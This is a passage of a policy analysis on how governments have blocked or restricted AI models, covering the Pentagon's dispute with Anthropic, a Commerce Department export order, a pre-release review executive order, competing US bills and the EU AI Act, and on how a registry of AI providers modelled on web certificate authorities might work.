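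On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

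### Two models switched off overnight

The second block came faster and reached far more people. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched off both models for everybody late that evening.

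AI companies do not usually know their customers' nationality, so an order to block foreigners can end up blocking everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need a way to check nationality.

The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic called it an export-controls directive that cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, links the letter to a report that Amazon is said to have given the administration. The report described a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5, and White House officials feared that China might use it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models.

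Two weeks later the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small group of government-approved organisations, as the consultancy Stratfor reports. By November Anthropic was releasing a newer version of Fable.

The speed may have been justified. If strangers could use Mythos 5 to break into computer systems, waiting for a hearing would have been dangerous, as it would have been when browser makers were dealing with eMudhra's weak keys. But only a small group could check how serious the jailbreak was, while anyone could check the keys. The courts could not easily have checked the decision either, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the general law under which judges review federal agencies. A company can argue little more than that an order is unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers.

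The June block also worked much better than removing a CA does. Both models ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, and customers had no copies to keep using. The government could not have done the same with a model whose weights were already public.

### Chip plants in China lose their trusted status

The Commerce Department can also use export law more slowly and openly. Several foreign-owned chip plants in China had Validated End User status before the department offered it to data centres, and they used it to import American manufacturing equipment.

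On 29 August 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw this status from the plants of the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, including one that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. A few days later, Taiwan's TSMC disclosed that its plant in Nanjing would also lose it. The companies had until 31 December to obtain ordinary licences.

The department did not accuse them of breaking the programme's rules. It called their status a loophole that put American manufacturers at a disadvantage, because no American-owned plant had the same privilege. It said it would grant licences for what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not for expansion or better technology. It expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year.

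Around the end of December, the department gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC licences covering the whole of 2026, so the paperwork did not take the form the companies had feared. Their plants kept producing chips, but the companies now needed the US government's permission every year.

This removal most resembles Mozilla's retirement of old root certificates, since it involved advance notice and no alleged misconduct. But unlike a CA, which can create a new root, a chipmaker cannot move a plant worth billions of dollars. An operator that builds a data centre because its place on the list guarantees a supply of chips cannot move it either, and the government can change its policy at any time, even if the operator keeps every promise it made.

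### When a voluntary review works like a licence

Ten days before the June order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a review of new AI models before their release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. The review has three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
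2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with anyone else outside the company.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" that get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Nobody can enforce the order in court either, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misclassified its model cannot appeal under the order.

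In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepted the description of the scheme as voluntary and warned that it might be too weak, because developers could decline to take part, the definition might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. It also raised for Congress the question of how the suspension of Anthropic's model might affect companies' willingness to comply.

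Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks the effect is already clear. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

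*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that no single measure amounts to a licence, but that together they have the same effect. It argues that after Anthropic lost access to its own customers overnight, no competitor could treat a government request as optional. OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a general release.

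Conner's political opponents agree with part of this. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the arrangement an involuntary system of preapproval. By contrast, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order's disclaimer rules out an "FDA for AI", an agency that must approve each model as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It adds that the classified tests could one day support such an agency.

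Conner's argument is convincing about how companies behave, but less so about the framework itself. The order to Anthropic and the delay to GPT-5.6 both came more than a month before officials finished the framework, so they show what the administration was willing to do without one. A published framework might even limit the administration's freedom by specifying which models need a review and when the government must finish it.

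The list of trusted partners is also secret. These customers are approved for early access, which can be very valuable when a new model finds software flaws before anyone else can. Conner imagines an administration giving early access to one political party and not the other. Nobody has reported this, but it would be hard to detect without a public list or public selection criteria.

The White House is still setting requirements as it goes along. In early December, a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

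### Four bills and the burden of proof

Congress could replace these improvised powers with a law, and members have proposed several. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes the bill that Anthropic circulated privately and Politico published in October.

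| Bill | Who could block a model | On what proof | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | The federal government | That the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | None needed; a model cannot come out until it has approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The Secretary of Commerce | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies |
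| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who need no licence |

The difference matters in practice when the evidence is unclear. Suppose half of a model's evaluators think it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus and the other half doubt it. Under the MONITOR Act, the model would stay unreleased until the regulator was satisfied. Under the FRONTIER or SAFE Act, it could be released unless an official decided to stop it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would probably lose because the experts were evenly divided.

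The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the strictest on release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The Act would at least put the duty to seek approval into a public law.

They nevertheless regard the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three, mainly because it applies earlier in development. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, and developers would be liable when a model took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At the recent pace of AI development, several generations of models could appear in that time.

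Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in force, but Obernolte has not put his name to the revision.

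Anthropic's draft has drawn the most criticism. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. His argument has some merit, since the Commerce Department did not need a judge's permission in June. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

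By then the government had acted against Anthropic twice without first going to court, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved. But any developer benefits commercially if its models are hard to block, and "imminent" is a demanding test for a technology whose harms may appear months after release. A law could let officials block a model at once but require them to justify the decision to a judge within days. That would protect a developer from a mistaken or vindictive order without leaving a dangerous model available while the judge considers the case.

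### The EU's power to withdraw a model

None of the American bills is law, but the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission take general-purpose models off the market. The Commission has been able to use this power, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office can demand a developer's documents. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, it can test the model through the developer's ordinary interface or with access to the source code. Independent scientists who advise the Commission can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. The Commission may then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

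Article 93 of the Act oddly sets a lower threshold for withdrawing a model than for requiring measures to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may require such measures only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", while withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". The EU's general principle of proportionality should stop the Commission from choosing the harsher remedy on weaker evidence, but a developer might have to go to court to establish that.

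The developer has more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, though it can act sooner in an emergency. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. If it ignores the Commission, it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

National authorities in Europe have already blocked chatbots under data-protection law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator issued an urgent order against ChatGPT over its use of personal data and its lack of age checks, and OpenAI made the service unavailable in Italy. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and a question about the user's age. In January 2025, the regulator also acted against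 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had claimed in its reply to the regulator that European law did not apply to it.

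## Which of these rules would work for a registry of AI providers?

Governments have blocked AI services without a registry, so building one makes sense only if it would lead to fairer or better-informed decisions. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* argues that three features of the web's lists of trusted certificate authorities would strengthen any system in which people delegate trust: outsiders can see what a trusted party has issued, credentials expire quickly, and somebody enforces consequences for misconduct. All three depend on facts about certificates that are only partly true of AI services.

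### How far the comparison holds

A certificate authority claims that a key belongs to a website, and the site's owner can tell immediately if the claim is false. Some claims about AI companies are nearly as narrow. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, with a national registry listing each one's owner and public keys. Anyone dealing with an agent could then check its signature in milliseconds. The proposal cites website certificates as a precedent, and the comparison works well for identity and ownership.

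It works badly for conduct. A model may give medical advice, write software or send emails, and nobody outside the company knows what every answer should have been. The service also changes. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that the vendor decides which version a model's name refers to, how to route each request and which safety filters apply. A customer who tested a service in March may be using something different in April. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, therefore want an evaluator's finding to cover only a particular version, use and set of conditions.

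AI failures can also hurt people who never relied on the provider. A CA that only Microsoft trusts endangers only users of Microsoft's software, and a provider that leaks prompts mainly harms its own customers. Buyers can reduce the risk of leaks by choosing providers from a strict list. But if a model helps somebody break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer whichever list the hospital follows.

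Replacing an AI model is also harder than replacing a certificate, which a website owner can do in days without visitors noticing. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how their company, Verint, replaced the model behind a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They tested eleven candidates. Two could not keep to the required output format, three were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow. Of the five left, only one was available in every region, and it could not process files, so the company needed two models to replace the old one.

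Many customers are slow to replace a retired model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied public software projects that used models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82 per cent of the changes to a new model came after the old one had shut down, and only 27 per cent of those late changes came within a month of the shutdown. Some of the projects were probably not in active use, since nearly half of the late changes mentioned no fault. But only 8 per cent of the changes that named a new model moved to another company, so a removal from the registry that forced every customer to leave a provider would probably be more disruptive than the retirements Kim studied.

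Dependence on a provider has limits, however. In simple applications, switching models typically added only six lines of code, and the harder work is checking whether the new model's answers are good enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which was much cheaper. The paper also notes that closed models handled about 80 per cent of the text on OpenRouter in mid-2025, although open ones cost far less and performed about 90 per cent as well. It cites this as evidence of switching costs, but some customers may have chosen closed models because they performed better.

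### Who would enforce the list?

A browser checks its list on every connection. Several kinds of organisation could do part of that job for AI.

| Possible enforcer | What it could do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm | Stop running a removed provider's models | Has no control over privately owned computers |
| Chip seller | Refuse to supply more chips | Cannot take back chips it has delivered |
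| Marketplace | Stop sending requests to the provider | Protects only its own customers |
| Insurer | Refuse to cover companies that use the provider | Usually acts only when a policy comes up for renewal |
| Public buyer | Refuse to buy from the provider | Leaves private customers unaffected |

Cloud firms look the most promising because many AI providers rent computers from them. Ansari (2026) examines 20 ways to govern AI services in use in *Beyond Training* and finds that 15 could build on technology large companies already operate. None would be adequate against a technically capable state that ran the service itself. Privacy is another obstacle because checking individual requests can mean reading what people type. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable.

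Enforcing a removal is easier than monitoring requests, because the cloud firm only has to know which customer is the removed provider. But that provider could rent computers under another name or divide its work among several firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that each cloud firm's records cover only its own customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that cloud firms would probably have to share information to catch customers who split their computing to avoid a limit.

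Insurers have a financial reason to care about removals, since they pay when a client causes harm. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes giving high-risk AI systems digital certificates whose status insurers and regulators could check at any time. An insurer would then learn quickly that a provider had been removed, but a client could keep using that provider until the client's insurance expired.

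Customers' own software could check the list before sending a request, as a browser does, but few programs are ready for this. In Kim's sample, only 3 per cent of the model changes were in code that sent requests through a common layer where a developer could add the check. In 94 per cent, developers had to edit the program itself.

A registry would therefore do best to start with cloud platforms and marketplaces, which can block a provider automatically. Public buyers could give providers a reason to join by purchasing only from those on the list.

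None of these enforcers can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, and Ansari adds that further training can remove its safeguards. A registry could still cover companies that host downloadable models for others. These hosts resemble CAs more closely than other AI providers do, because several may offer the same weights. If the registry removes one host, its customers can switch to another and keep using the same model.

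### Incident reports and public logs

Requiring public incident reports would work for AI providers if the registry clearly defined what they must report. Google requires CAs to report every breach of the rules, however small, while under AI laws the duty to report tends to depend on whether an incident was serious. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may be part of the reason. A registry could instead list events that always require a report, such as an outsider reading customers' prompts or an agent entering a computer system without permission. It could give providers a few weeks to fix a security hole before the report became public.

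Public logs need more adaptation, because much of the evidence about AI companies is confidential. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full findings to the company and the body that oversees evaluators. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. *AI Deployment Authorisation* suggests putting a hash of the audit file in each certificate. If a public log held these hashes, nobody could later change a confidential report without detection. A hash of METR's full report on Anthropic, for example, would let Congress confirm that any copy it obtained matched the original.

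### Scope, expiry and lesser penalties

Trust should be narrower for an AI provider than for a CA, but only some limits are easy to enforce. Chrome could confine the French agency ANSSI to French domains by checking the domain name in each certificate. A cloud platform could confine a provider to certain data centres or customers. Limits on what the AI is used for would depend mostly on contracts, because the same chatbot can draft a letter and diagnose a rash.

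Another question of scope is whether to list companies or models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules based on a model's characteristics may soon be out of date, partly because a system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model. A registry could record facts that change slowly, such as ownership and security practices, for each company and attach each evaluation to the version tested.

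Expiring authorisations would need longer terms than certificates. Almost any program rejects an expired certificate, but the expiry of an AI authorisation has no effect unless an enforcer acts on it. Short terms would also give the registry's operator more power over providers, as foreign chipmakers in China found with their yearly licences. Customers also need notice. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing one service, 13 per cent of the changes Kim found came too late, compared with 89 per cent for Anthropic's notices of two to four months. A yearly authorisation with several months' warning of any refusal to renew seems reasonable, along with a separate power to block a provider in an emergency.

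Graded sanctions would also work well for AI providers. OpenRouter withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, a milder step than removing a provider. A registry could also order extra tests or stop a provider from taking new customers. But the provider must be able to apply the restriction. Anthropic could not do so when the Commerce Department barred only foreigners from two of its models.

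### When several lists help

Several independent lists protect a provider from one operator's mistake, but they also give a dangerous provider more chances to be accepted. Suppose five operators judge providers independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a given safe provider. The chance that all five reject it is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a given dangerous provider, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

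A lenient list is tolerable when the harm falls on customers who chose it, but not when a listed provider's model could help someone attack a power grid. Separate lists could therefore work for privacy, reliability and security, where buyers have different needs, but they fail to protect outsiders unless every list applies the same minimum standard. In practice, the lists' operators would also copy one another, as browser makers often do, which would reduce both the protection that separate lists offer and the danger of a lenient one.

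### Who judges, and who checks the judge?

There is little evidence that Google has abused its double role, but judging a model takes more discretion than checking a certificate, so an AI registry should keep its operator separate from the companies that compete for a place on it. Competitors should be free to submit evidence, because they often have the expertise to find faults. Amazon, for example, is said to have supplied the report behind the June order against Anthropic. But competitors should not vote on whether to remove a rival.

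A registry of AI providers should not copy the web's rule that lets certificate authorities choose their own auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) accepts auditors chosen by the audited company only where people understand the risks well and the test is standardised. Few tests of advanced AI models meet both conditions.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and that a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators. They work for groups involved in evaluation and would probably benefit from a larger market for it, but earlier research also supports this approach. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) found significant benefits in having a regulator choose the auditor or pay from a central fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and that staff should wait before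 moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

A common fund may not be enough by itself, since the Gujarat pollution experiment tested it only together with other changes. In the second year, for example, Duflo and colleagues also linked auditors' pay to their accuracy.

American states are adopting only some of these rules. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly audits by financially independent auditors. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, lets the state approve evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them.

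An AI registry would also have to explain removals and handle appeals better than the web does, because AI removals can depend on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputed findings to evaluators who had no part in the original test. An emergency block could lapse after, say, 14 days unless an independent panel renewed it. A deadline would matter because Anthropic waited three months for the Pentagon to answer its request for reconsideration.

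### What removing a large provider would involve

An AI registry needs a rule that customers must have another provider to switch to before theirs is removed. The web has no general rule like this for CAs, which can sign many more certificates with the equipment they have. AI providers need more chips to serve more people, so the remaining providers can run out of capacity.

Suppose a provider serves 35 per cent of all demand for AI services, and its rivals together have enough spare capacity to serve another 10 per cent. If the registry removes the provider immediately, the rivals can take on 10 points of its demand. The other 25 points, about 71 per cent of the provider's business, have no service.

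Now suppose all its customers have 90-day contracts and equal amounts expire each day. The registry leaves existing contracts in force but forbids renewals. About 0.39 points of demand (35 ÷ 90) move to the rivals each day, so the rivals run out of spare capacity in about 26 days (10 ÷ 0.39).

| Day | Demand that has moved | Met from spare capacity | New capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
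| 26 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 45 | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 90 | 35 | 10 | 25 |

From day 26, the rivals must add about 0.39 points of capacity every day. If they can add only 5 points a month, adding the 25 points will take five months, and the registry will have to allow some renewals. Some of the capacity might come from the removed provider, because its chips become idle as customers leave. If it rented them from a cloud firm, a rival could rent them next. This would not help if the provider was removed because of a fault in the data centre.

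A provider with 0.5 per cent of demand would be much easier to remove. Its rivals' spare capacity could absorb 20 times that demand, so the registry could remove the provider the same day without causing a shortage. Its customers would still have to test a new model, and some would have no working service in the meantime.

Large providers would therefore be safer from removal than small ones that posed the same danger to each customer, even though the large providers would expose far more people to it. The rivals could prevent this by keeping 35 points of capacity idle, but they serve only 65 points, so they would need about 54 per cent more capacity than they normally use, which nobody is likely to pay for.

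A continuity plan would be cheaper. The registry could require large providers to file one before they join, and require hospitals and other essential services to keep a second model tested and ready. If an emergency forced the registry to remove a provider immediately, essential services would get the rivals' 10 points first. The plan needs regular rehearsal, because experience alone may not be enough. Among the 85 projects Kim found that had been through two or more retirements, 73 per cent of changes were late both times.

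### The case against any registry

Many of a registry's costs are fixed, so they weigh most on small companies. A $150,000 audit, the top of the range an insider gave for CAs, would take 0.015 per cent of a provider's annual revenue if that revenue were $1 billion, but 7.5 per cent if it were $2 million. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate. Those companies can afford costly rules more easily than new competitors can.

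It is hard to exempt small companies without also exempting dangerous models. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency roughly triples every year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about a twenty-seventh as many three years later. A rule covering every model as capable as today's best would therefore gradually reach much smaller companies, while a rule fixed at 10²⁶ operations could miss later models that are just as capable. New York's revenue threshold of $500 million spares small companies, but it would also exempt one with a dangerous model.

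A registry also carries a political danger. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects any agency that can hold back models to favour established companies and punish those the government dislikes. Customers may also mistake a listing for proof that a service is safe.

These are good reasons to be wary of a mandatory licence for providers, but much weaker reasons to oppose a public record of incidents and removals. Companies already face exclusion without a registry, and customers often cannot find out which ones or why, as with the three providers that OpenRouter dropped. Londoño himself thinks the White House's informal system may be worse than formal licensing, because a process established by law would require published reasons and a right of appeal. Brookings also accepts the need for standards and a dedicated regulator.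 McKernon and colleagues left licences out of their proposed register because safety standards were still immature.

### A state licensor, competing lists or a shared ledger

The case for a single state licensor is strongest where a failure would hurt outsiders. Companies could not look for a more lenient registry, and the licensor could use classified evidence that private bodies never see. Courts and voters could also hold it to account. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that many decisions about AI, such as what counts as discrimination, involve values, and that unelected industry committees should not make them.

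The drawback is that one mistaken or vindictive decision would exclude a provider from the whole country. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a contract disagreement can turn into a finding about security. An article in Lawfare proposes a compromise based on financial regulation, in which the largest AI companies would have to join an industry body supervised by a government agency. This would bring in more expertise, but companies could use the body to delay costly rules, as CAs did when they voted down shorter certificate lifetimes in 2019.

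Hadfield and Clark still prefer the licensed private regulators they proposed in 2019. Each regulator could seek licences in several countries, so an AI company might satisfy many governments through one regulator. Competitors would have a reason to expose a regulator that let its clients cheat. Hadfield and Clark admit that the market could fail if only two or three companies make a given kind of AI, and they cite the regulation of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about weak government oversight.

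Competing lists worked better on the web partly because users choose a list when they choose a browser. A CA cannot swap Chrome's root program for a more lenient one to reach people who use Chrome. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, by contrast, the AI company chooses and pays its regulator. Private lists would have a better chance if customers, cloud platforms or public buyers chose which one to follow.

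The case for a decentralised ledger comes from distrust of anyone who might hold the top keys. A reader commenting on *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium website, argues that a central authority would be an ideal target for hackers, lobbyists and foreign governments. The commenter would put the rules on a ledger run jointly by European institutions, researchers and companies. No member could then change the rules alone or secretly switch the system off.

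A ledger would make secret changes much harder, but certificate logs already make them detectable without requiring a group to agree on each entry. The ledger would not determine whether a provider had leaked prompts or a model had become dangerous. People would still have to judge the evidence, and if the ledger only recorded their votes, somebody would have to decide who could vote. In an emergency like eMudhra's, the members would also have to agree within hours.
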